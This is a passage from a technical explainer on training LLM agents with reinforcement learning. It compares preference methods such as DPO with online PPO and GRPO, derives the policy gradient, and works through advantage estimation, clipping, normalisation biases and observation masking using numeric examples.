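| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who supplies the signal | Reviewers, through a reward model | Reviewers | Hidden tests |
| What the signal scores | The text of one patch | Which of two patches is better | The repository at the end of the episode |
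| Does the agent see what its own actions do? | Usually not, since it writes a single answer | No, it trains on stored text | Yes, at every turn |
| Data | Fresh patches, scored by a model fitted to old choices | Fixed | Fresh episodes |
| Cost of a label | A reviewer's time for each pair, then one cheap run of the reward model per patch | A reviewer's time for each pair | Building the environment once, then a container and a test run per attempt |
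| How the signal fails | The reward model overrates a tidy patch that doesn't work | The reviewer misses a bug, or the pairs show mistakes that the policy no longer makes | The tests miss a side effect or reject a valid fix |

I think the third row matters most for an agent. An agent that runs the program after its edit and sees a new error can learn to recover from that error. Stored episodes also contain observations, but they respond to commands from the model that produced the episodes. If the current policy would search for "table" where the old one searched for "export", the stored episodes don't show what that search would return.

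### Mixing the two

The table groups a source of judgement with an algorithm, but developers can combine the two as they like. PPO and GRPO accept any number as a reward, whether from a test or a trained model. *SWE-World* (2026) trains software agents with a variant of GRPO without running their code. One 32-billion-parameter model predicts what each command would print, and another predicts whether the final patch would pass the tests. The reward is 1 or 0, as with real tests, but because a model predicts it, it can be wrong in the same ways as a reward from a model of human preferences.

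Test results can also become preference data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the steps for AgentQ, an early method of this kind:

1. Run the current policy several times on each task.
2. Score every episode by its result.
3. Take the episode with the highest reward as the preferred one and the episode with the lowest as the rejected one.
4. Apply the DPO loss to the probabilities of the two whole episodes.
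5. Generate new episodes with the updated policy and repeat.

*ToolBrain* (2025), a software framework for training agents, scores episodes with one reward function and can then train with either GRPO or DPO.

The two passes and six failures among the eight attempts at the empty-table bug could supply up to twelve pairs. If all eight had failed, there would be no pairs, and DPO would learn as little from the attempts as GRPO would. When Lanchantin and colleagues built pairs from maths answers, they had to skip roughly half the questions in each batch for this reason.

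DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which describes judges who sometimes disagree. This doesn't quite fit pairs of passing and failing episodes, because a reliable test suite always ranks a pass above a fail. Under the model, no finite difference in reward makes a preference certain, so the loss keeps pushing the two episodes' rewards apart for as long as training continues. Comparing whole episodes also doesn't show which turn made the difference.

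### Does the loss matter, or the freshness of the data?

Lanchantin and colleagues designed the cleanest test of this, although their tasks only required single answers to maths problems and ordinary user requests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the copy of the model that writes the answers received the latest weights: never (offline), every 100, 10 or 5 updates, or after every update (online). A program checked the maths answers, and a reward model scored the replies to user requests.

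| Training | Maths (Math500, % correct) | User requests (AlpacaEval, % wins) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Offline DPO scored lowest of the trained models on both tasks. When the answers were reasonably fresh, DPO and GRPO were about equal in maths, and DPO did better on user requests. Refreshing the answers only every 100 updates still gave 58.9% in maths. At least for single answers, the large loss comes from stale data rather than from using pairs.

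There is less evidence on agents. The AppWorld comparison in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* includes two preference methods. DPO with pairs from a tree search scored 57.0%, and DMPO, a version of DPO for multi-turn episodes, scored 59.0%. GRPO fell between them at 58.0%. The paper's own method, LOOP, a form of PPO that compares each episode with others on the same task, reached 71.3%. GRPO also trains online with environment rewards but did not beat both preference methods, so LOOP's lead must owe a good deal to how it carries out the updates.

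*Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang et al., 2025) used DPO on bug-fixing episodes from 817 environments. The agent attempted each bug, and unit tests determined which attempts succeeded. For the failures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote hints, such as a plan or a pointer to the right file, and the agent tried again. The training data paired each success, hinted or not, with an unhinted failure on the same bug. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning and one round of offline DPO, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 9.4% to 22.4%.

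That result is only 1.6 points from the 20.8% reached by supervised fine-tuning on successful episodes alone, a difference well inside the reported uncertainty of about 3.5 points on each score. Golubev and colleagues got a much larger gain over fine-tuning by using online reinforcement learning with the same model, but they also had about nine times as many tasks and a more capable harness, so this isn't a fair comparison of online training with DPO. Da and colleagues expected an online algorithm to do better.

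Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, report the best result for preference training on agents. They compare single actions instead of whole episodes. At each step of an expert's episode, the current policy proposes four actions, none of which are executed. The method discards any that match the expert's action, then pairs the expert's action as the preferred answer with the most probable remaining proposal as the rejected one. A supervised loss on the expert's actions stops their probability from falling, and the method periodically collects new mistakes from the updated policy. It also rewrites both actions in several formats so that the policy learns which action to choose, not how to format it.

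On the retail tasks of τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 21.7% after supervised fine-tuning, 41.4% with Agentic-DPO and 40.0% with online GRPO. Agentic-DPO matched GRPO without running the environment during training, but it requires expert episodes collected beforehand. It also treats any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. If the expert opened the export module and the policy proposed reading its tests first, training would push the policy away from a sensible step.

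Other comparisons give mixed results. On competitive programming problems, *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) cites scores of 22.4% for PPO and 0% for DPO trained on a fixed dataset. PPO also far outperformed a version of DPO trained on the model's own fresh answers, which is hard to explain by stale data alone. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, a language model writes plans for a separate agent, and training the planner with DPO gave a success rate of 0.21, against 0.18 with GRPO. The paper attributes this to the fact that choosing between plans is naturally a matter of comparison. The gap is only nine instructions, so I wouldn't rely on it.

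### What preference signals are still for

Some of the qualities developers want in a model's responses have no test. GLM-5's reinforcement learning has a reasoning stage, then an agentic stage, and finally a general stage that covers conversation, writing, role-play and translation. In the general stage, the team aims for basic correctness, "emotional intelligence" and quality specific to each kind of task. They put correctness first because a polished answer with a factual error can mislead the user.

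Three kinds of reward work together in this stage:

| Reward | Strength | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | Precise and easy to interpret | Cover only what someone can write as a fixed rule |
| Outcome reward models, which score an answer directly | Consistent scores and efficient training | Easier to exploit through superficial patterns |
| Generative reward models, which are language models that write an evaluation | Harder to exploit | Scores vary more |

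A rule can check the length of a condolence letter, and a scoring model can rate the letter quickly but may learn to reward stock phrases of sympathy. A generative judge is more likely to detect that the phrases are empty, though it might give the same letter a different mark another time. The team also used answers by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written text tended to make the writing verbose and formulaic.

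Reward models are useful for coding agents too, because the hidden tests aren't available when a user brings a new bug. Da and colleagues trained one on their passing and failing patches, with a pairwise loss. Using it to pick the best of 32 patches for each bug raised their agent's score from 22.4% to 27.8%. The training labels came from tests instead of human reviewers, and the reward model could then score patches for bugs that had no tests yet.

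## How do PPO and GRPO turn a reward into an update?

The training algorithm uses the eight attempts at the empty-table bug to estimate how much a small increase in each of the model's billions of weights would raise or lower the expected reward $J(\theta)$. These derivatives together form the gradient, $\nabla J(\theta)$, and an update moves the weights a small step along it. PPO and GRPO estimate the gradient from the same basic formula, but differ mainly in the number by which they multiply each token's contribution.

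### The policy gradient

Written as a sum over every possible episode, the expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$. The reward of a particular episode doesn't depend on the weights. Once the agent has submitted a certain patch, the tests pass or fail no matter how likely that patch was. Only the probability changes with the weights, so

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\, \nabla P_\theta(\tau).$$

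This is correct but useless as it stands. Nobody can list every possible episode, and the sum is not an average over episodes that the policy would produce, so sampling can't approximate it. The *log-derivative identity* solves the problem. The derivative of $\log f$ is $f'/f$, which means that $\nabla P_\theta(\tau) = P_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)$. Substituting this into the sum gives

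$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

Now the gradient is an average over the policy's own episodes, and eight attempts are enough for a rough estimate of it.

The logarithm has a second benefit. The probability of an episode is a product of the model's choices and the environment's responses, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum:

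$$\log P_\theta(\tau) = \log P(o_0) + \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) + \sum_{t} \log P(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The first and last terms don't contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero. What remains is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

This is why training needs no model of the shell, the search engine or the tests. Shen and colleagues apply the result to plain text generation, where the next state is certain, but it also holds when the next state is random. A test that fails at random only affects which episodes are sampled. The result does require that the weights influence the observations only through the agent's actions. If a simulated customer ran on the same weights as the agent, for example, the last term would no longer vanish.

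REINFORCE estimates this average from sampled episodes. Each $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction that makes an action more likely, and the reward scales the step in that direction. With rewards of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the update makes the tokens in the two passing episodes more likely, and the six failures contribute nothing. In this basic form, REINFORCE amounts to fine-tuning on successful episodes just sampled from the current policy.

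### Why a baseline costs nothing

To learn from the failures as well, the algorithm subtracts a baseline $b$ from the reward, so that a worse-than-expected episode gets a negative weight. This seems as if it should change the answer, but on average it doesn't. For a single choice of action, the baseline adds the following to the expected gradient (apart from a minus sign):

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\big] = b \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\, \frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid h)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)} = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

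The action probabilities sum to 1, so raising some lowers others, and the effects of giving every action the same weight cancel out.

Suppose that, in a toy version of the bug, the agent makes one choice, between opening the export module (which always leads to a pass) and opening another file (which never does). A single weight $\theta$ sets the probability of opening the export module, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If $p = 0.25$, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1 - p = 0.75$ for opening the export module and $-p = -0.25$ for opening the other file.

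Without a baseline, the quarter of attempts that pass contribute 0.75 each and the failures contribute 0, for a mean of 0.1875. With a baseline of 0.25, a pass contributes $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$. A failure contributes $-0.25 \times -0.25 = 0.0625$, because making the wrong file less likely makes the right one more likely. The mean is still 0.1875, but the variance falls from 0.105 to 0.047.

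The baseline may depend on the task and on everything that happened before the action. It may not depend on the action itself, because then $b$ could not move outside the sum. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, explain that a very good choice of baseline is the expected reward from that point on, $V(h_t)$. Writing $Q(h_t, a_t)$ for the expected reward after taking action $a_t$, the *advantage* is

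$$A(h_t, a_t) = Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t).$$

The advantage, $Q - V$, is positive when the action is better than what the policy would do on average. Using it as the weight in the policy gradient gives almost the lowest variance possible. But we don't know $Q$ or $V$ exactly, so we have to estimate the advantage, and PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they do this.

### PPO's value model

PPO trains a second network, the *value model*, to predict $V(h_t)$ from the episode so far. Suppose it predicts a 25% chance of success from the bug report alone and 40% once the agent has read the export module. Opening that module seems to have helped, and PPO can estimate that benefit before the episode's outcome is known.

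The *temporal-difference error* measures each such change:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which is zero until the end, and the discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models. If the value model were perfect, $\delta_t$ would equal the advantage on average. A real value model makes mistakes, so *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), the subject of the 2015 paper, also counts the later changes:

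$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later changes. The table shows the calculation for a passing episode with invented predictions. Each turn is one step in the table for brevity, but PPO for language models usually treats each token as a step.

| Turn | Predicted success before it | $\delta_t$ (advantage at $\lambda = 0$) | Advantage at $\lambda = 0.5$ | Advantage at $\lambda = 1$ |
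| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searches for "export" | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Opens the export module | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Edits the function | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Runs the program | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Submits, and the tests pass | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

These columns are easiest to compute from the bottom up, because each advantage is the turn's $\delta_t$ plus $\lambda$ times the advantage in the row below (with $\gamma = 1$).

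At $\lambda = 1$, all the later predictions cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before the turn. The opening search has an advantage of 0.75. If the agent had made the same search and then botched the edit, the search's advantage would have been −0.25. This estimate is right on average even if the value model is poor, but it varies a lot because it includes the randomness in every later turn. At $\lambda = 0$, the search's advantage is 0.05 whether or not the agent botches the edit.

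The steadier estimate depends on the value model's accuracy. If the model wrongly predicts a 60% chance of success after the agent opens an irrelevant file, then at $\lambda = 0$ opening that file earns a large positive advantage in every episode. Schulman and colleagues considered such bias more harmful than variance because the policy can settle on a poor solution even with unlimited data. Values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 trade bias against variance.

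The value model learns from the same episodes as the policy. Its target at each step is its old prediction plus the estimated advantage, and training reduces the squared difference between its current prediction and that target. At $\lambda = 1$, the target is the final reward. *DeepSeekMath* points out that it is difficult to train the value model to predict accurately at every token because usually only the last token receives a reward.

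In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-7B with PPO on preference data, using four values of $\lambda$. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as they lowered it to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the variance is modest and there's little reason to accept bias to reduce it. But their experiments used single responses and a reward model, and they note that accepting some bias to reduce variance is worthwhile when the environment is very random. An agent with dozens of tool calls may be closer to that case.

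### Importance ratios and clipping

The policy gradient is an average over episodes from the current policy, so strictly speaking, every update makes all existing episodes out of date. Discarding them after one update would be wasteful when each episode takes dozens of model calls and a test run, so PPO makes several updates from each batch.

To allow for the change in the policy, PPO multiplies each token's advantage by an *importance ratio*:

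$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

In this formula, $a_t$ is a single token, $h_t$ is all the text before it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the episode. If a token is twice as likely under the current policy as under the old one, it appears half as often in the old data as it would in new data, so the ratio doubles its weight. At the first update, the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1. The gradient of $\rho_t$ is then $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, and the method reduces to the ordinary policy gradient.

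The ratio alone doesn't prevent the policy from changing too much. If a token has a positive advantage, its term in the objective keeps growing as the token becomes more likely, and repeated updates on the same data can push it far beyond what a few episodes justify. PPO's solution is the clipped objective

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

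where $\operatorname{clip}$ replaces a ratio outside the range by the nearest limit and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2.

The old policy gave a probability of 0.20 to the "if" that begins the check for zero rows in the agent's edit, and this token's advantage is +0.40. After a few updates on the same batch, its probability is 0.26, so the ratio is 1.3. The unclipped term is $1.3 \times 0.40 = 0.52$, the clipped term is $1.2 \times 0.40 = 0.48$, and the minimum is 0.48. Raising the token's probability further wouldn't change this minimum, so its gradient is zero and the token contributes nothing to the update.

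Now suppose that the same token had a negative advantage, or that its probability had fallen to 0.14. There are four cases:

| Advantage | Probability now | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Effect of the token on the next update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.40 | 0.26 | 1.3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 | None |
| +0.40 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 | Raises its probability |
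| −0.40 | 0.26 | 1.3 | −0.52 | −0.48 | −0.52 | Lowers its probability |
| −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.7 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.32 | None |

Taking the minimum makes the clipping one-sided. Once a token's probability has moved far enough in the direction set by the sign of its advantage, the token stops contributing to the gradient. If its probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient still pushes it back. Because all tokens share the same weights, updates from other tokens can move the probability of "if" past the clipping limit of 0.24, even when its own gradient is zero.

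In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, and slightly lower with limits of 0.1 and 0.3. Penalizing changes in the policy instead of clipping gave an average of at most 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task.

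Those policies were tiny networks that started from random weights. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained language models on preference data, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference. How much clipping matters depends on the number of updates per batch. *DeepSeekMath* used only one, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect.

### GRPO's group average

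GRPO keeps the ratio and the clipping but drops the value model. It samples a group of $G$ episodes for the same task and computes the advantage of episode $i$ from the rewards alone:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} R_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} (R_j - \mu)^2}$$

The mean $\mu$ serves as the baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation $s$ puts all tasks on a similar scale. For the empty-table bug, $\mu = 2/8 = 0.25$. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for each pass and 0.0625 for each failure, so their average is 0.1875 and $s = 0.433$. This gives

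$$\hat{A}_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} = +1.73, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} = -0.58.$$

The advantages of the two passes and six failures add up to zero. (Software that divides by $G - 1$ instead of $G$ inside the square root gets $s = 0.463$, and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.) If all eight rewards are equal, both the numerator and $s$ are zero. According to Shen and colleagues, implementations then either skip the group or add a small constant to $s$, and either way the group contributes nothing to this part of the update.

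Every token of an episode gets the same advantage. In a failed episode where the agent found the right file and then wrote a bad edit, the search command gets an advantage of −0.58, just like the edit. Ideally, these misplaced penalties average out, because searches that find the right file should appear more often in successful episodes than in failed ones.

Write $c_{i,t}$ for PPO's clipped term for token $t$ of episode $i$, now with $\hat{A}_i$ as the advantage. Training maximises the average of these terms, first over the tokens of each episode and then over the group, minus a penalty:

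$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} \Big(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} c_{i,t}\Big)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens that the model wrote in episode $i$. The last term is the KL penalty, which GRPO subtracts from the objective instead of from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers per question.

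### Leaving one episode out

There is a small flaw in using the group mean as a baseline. The baseline should not depend on the action, but an episode's own reward is part of the mean. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language model training, avoids this by comparing each episode with the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

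For an attempt that fixes the bug, one of the other seven passed, so the baseline is $1/7 = 0.143$ and the advantage is +0.857. For a failed attempt, two of the other seven passed, so the baseline is $2/7 = 0.286$ and the advantage is −0.286.

The flaw turns out to be harmless. The rewards of the whole group add up to $R_i + (G-1)\,b_i$, so the group mean is $\mu = \frac{1}{G}\big(R_i + (G-1)\,b_i\big)$, and therefore

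$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

With eight episodes, subtracting the group mean gives +0.75 and −0.25, which are 7/8 of the RLOO advantages. This factor is the same for every episode, so a slightly larger step size makes up for it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which RLOO doesn't do, and this division changes what the policy learns.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

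Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that both of GRPO's divisions bias the update. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions.

The first bias is that GRPO weights a task according to how often the policy solves it. GRPO divides each task's advantages by that task's own standard deviation, which is small when nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail, so the advantages for those tasks become large. Many reinforcement learning programs instead normalise advantages over a whole batch, which scales every task equally.

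For rewards of 1 and 0, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the effect exactly. With $k$ passes in a group of $G$, the standard deviation is $s = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Let $d_+$ be the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the passing episodes and $d_-$ the average over the failures. Leaving clipping and length aside, a task's contribution to the update is

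$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = s\,(d_+ - d_-), \qquad g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = s^2\,(d_+ - d_-).$$

The direction is the same in both cases, away from the failures and towards the passes. Only the multiplier differs.

| Passes out of 8 | GRPO advantage of a pass | GRPO advantage of a failure | Multiplier in GRPO | Multiplier in Dr. GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
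| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.331 | 0.109 |

Under GRPO, the multiplier for a task as a whole is largest when its group splits evenly between passes and failures. Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap between these tasks and nearly decided ones. A task with one pass in eight gets 66% of the multiplier of an evenly split task under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, claims that GRPO gives nearly decided tasks the most weight and evenly split ones very little. That is true of the single rare episode, whose advantage is 2.65 when one episode in eight passes, compared with 1 in an even split, but it isn't true of the whole task, because the group has only one such episode. The size of the update also depends on how much passes and failures differ, $d_+ - d_-$, which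 varies from task to task.

With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the success probability $p$, which is $J$, whereas GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That slope is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 4.6 at $p = 0.05$, so under GRPO, raising a task's success rate from 5% to 6% counts more than twice as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. A developer may want extra weight on hard tasks, but GRPO gives the same extra weight to tasks that the policy already solves 95% of the time. The effect is also fairly mild with groups of practical size. Bay and Yearick used Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 maths problems to measure difficulty, and looked at the problems it solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. In the limit of large groups, these problems would account for 24.7% of GRPO's total update,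 against 13.9% of Dr. GRPO's. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%, because groups for these problems so often have identical rewards and contribute nothing.

In the same simulation, GRPO raised the hardest quarter of the problems to an average success rate of 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88%. But each simulated problem had its own single weight, so learning one problem couldn't help or hurt another. Part of the gap may come from GRPO's larger steps, because dividing by the standard deviation at least doubles every multiplier.

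That change of scale also matters in practice, because anyone who switches methods without adjusting the step size is testing the new scale along with the new method. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, for a group of eight with one pass, removing the division by the standard deviation shrinks the advantages nearly threefold, while removing the division by length enlarges the loss by a far greater factor.

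### Dividing by length

The second bias comes from the factor $1/|y_i|$. Suppose one failed attempt at the bug is 2,000 tokens long, and another, in which the agent keeps rerunning the program, is 20,000. Both have an advantage of −0.58. GRPO divides this by the number of tokens, so each token in the long failure gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the short one gets. Similarly, it reinforces each token in a short success more strongly than each token in a long one. Over many updates, the policy should shift toward short successes and long failures.

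The gradient of $J$ contains no division by episode length. The log-probability of an episode is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each token should get the full advantage. Dr. GRPO instead divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, so the scaling is the same for short and long episodes.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths problems. Answers grew longer as the reward rose with both methods, but only with GRPO did they keep growing after the reward had begun to level off. On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, although that is the obvious explanation for the difference.

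DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues suggest that the length bias caused some of the growth. R1-Zero's wrong answers were about 8,200 characters long, compared with 5,000 for its right ones. But the model it started from showed a similar pattern (about 1,040 compared with 620), and Liu and colleagues think that harder questions need longer answers and produce more errors.

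PPO implementations can have this problem too. PPO's original objective doesn't divide by the length of each response, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five of the popular open-source implementations they examined. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where the division is harmless because every text fills a context of fixed length.

All of these experiments used single answers. An agent's failures can vary much more in length, from a hasty submission to a loop that reaches the tool-call limit, so the dilution could be worse for agents.

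### What later recipes keep

DAPO (2025) is a widely used successor to GRPO. In the form that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, it still divides by the standard deviation, but it also divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of each episode's own length. A token in the 20,000-token failure therefore counts as much as one in the 2,000-token failure. A task whose episodes are all long still gets less weight per token than a task whose episodes are all short. The table compares the methods on the empty-table bug.

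| Method | Baseline | Divides by the standard deviation? | Divides by length? | Pass | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO | Mean of the other seven | No | No | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| GRPO | Mean of all eight | Yes | Yes, each episode's own | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | Mean of all eight | No | No, by a constant | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| DAPO | Mean of all eight | Yes | Yes, the group's total | +1.73 | −0.58 |

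DAPO also drops the KL penalty and trains only on groups that contain both passes and failures. None of these variants has displaced the others. *What Broke & Why*, from November 2026, presents Dr. GRPO, DAPO and RLOO as fixes to choose from, and recommends Dr. GRPO when answers grow longer without becoming more accurate. All of these variants compare each attempt with other attempts at the same task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), found that methods without a value model dominate current practice, and that nearly all methods rely on the full result of an episode instead of on predictions along the way.

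With clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60 before its gradient vanishes, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can only rise to 0.012. If the rare token starts an unusual but correct fix, the policy learns that fix very slowly, and over time its outputs become less varied. DAPO therefore sets the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability further from 1 than the lower limit.

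GSPO, another 2025 method that Shen and colleagues describe, addresses a different mismatch. GRPO gives one advantage to a whole response but clips each token's ratio separately. GSPO computes a single ratio for the response, the geometric mean of its token ratios, and clips that, so the response's tokens all stay in the update or all drop out.

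## How does the update handle tool outputs and out-of-date episodes?

PPO and GRPO both require a record of which tokens the policy sampled and how probable each one was at the time. This is easy to keep when a model is trained on a single answer immediately after generating it. But an agent's episode also contains tool output, which the policy didn't sample, and by the end of a long episode, training may have changed the weights that produced the first turns.

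### Masking the observations

A training program receives an episode as one sequence of tokens. For the empty-table bug, the sequence contains the agent's search command, the list of files the shell printed, the next command, and so on. The network computes a probability for every token, including the file names, so software written for single answers would train on all of them. In a failed attempt with an advantage of −0.58, this training would make the file names less likely, as if the agent had chosen them.

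The policy gradient contains no such terms, because the environment's responses don't depend on the weights. Training programs therefore apply a *loss mask* $I_t$, which is 1 for each token that the model wrote and 0 for each token of an observation. With $c_t$ for PPO's clipped term, an episode contributes

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t\, c_t.$$

The denominator counts only the model's own tokens, so a long tool output doesn't dilute the update. Tool outputs stay in the context because the model has to read them in later turns. According to *ReToolSQL* (2026), a paper on agents that query databases, training on the returned rows would also reward the model for memorising the contents of a particular database.

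In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how much the mask matters. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. When the model wrote a query between two search markers, the harness inserted the top three passages, and the model could take up to four actions per question. The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the stored one and 0 otherwise. Training questions came from two datasets, and test questions from those two and five others.

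After training with PPO, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% on the seven datasets. Reinforcement learning without a search engine gave 27.6%, and an untrained model given retrieved passages with the question scored 30.4%. Part of the lead over the untrained model may come from learning to phrase answers in a form that exact matching accepts. Even training without search beat an untrained model that answered directly (18.1%).

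Without the mask, the larger model's average fell from 43.1% to 34.3%, and it did worse on every dataset. The smaller model's average fell from 30.3% to 26.2%, although it did slightly better without the mask on two datasets. Jin and colleagues call the masked version consistently better, but this is strictly true only of the larger model.

Masking is now standard practice, but the policy can still be penalized for a tool's failure. If a sensible query returns a useless passage and the final answer is wrong, the update makes the query less likely. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "information-credit gap". Their method trains part of the search engine alongside the language model. On the same seven datasets, it beat the strongest baseline, which trained only the language model, by 7.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter model and by 2.3 points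 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

### Learning to predict what a tool returns

*What Broke & Why* recommends the same mask for supervised fine-tuning. According to the guide, a model trained without the mask learns to invent web pages and confirmation messages instead of calling the tool. The training loss keeps falling, so developers get no warning.

In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) question this rule. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 50,000 episodes of command-line work, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. One version of each model learned to predict only the agent's tokens. The other, called ActObs, also learned to predict the terminal's output. Both versions then went through the same GRPO training, with observations masked as usual. The table gives their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

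| Model | Fine-tuning targets | Success per attempt, before GRPO | Success per attempt, after GRPO | Solved at least once in 16 attempts, after GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters | Agent's tokens | 4.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | Agent's tokens and observations | 4.4% | 7.2% | 19.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | Agent's tokens | 9.2% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | Agent's tokens and observations | 7.9% | 11.0% | 27.0% |

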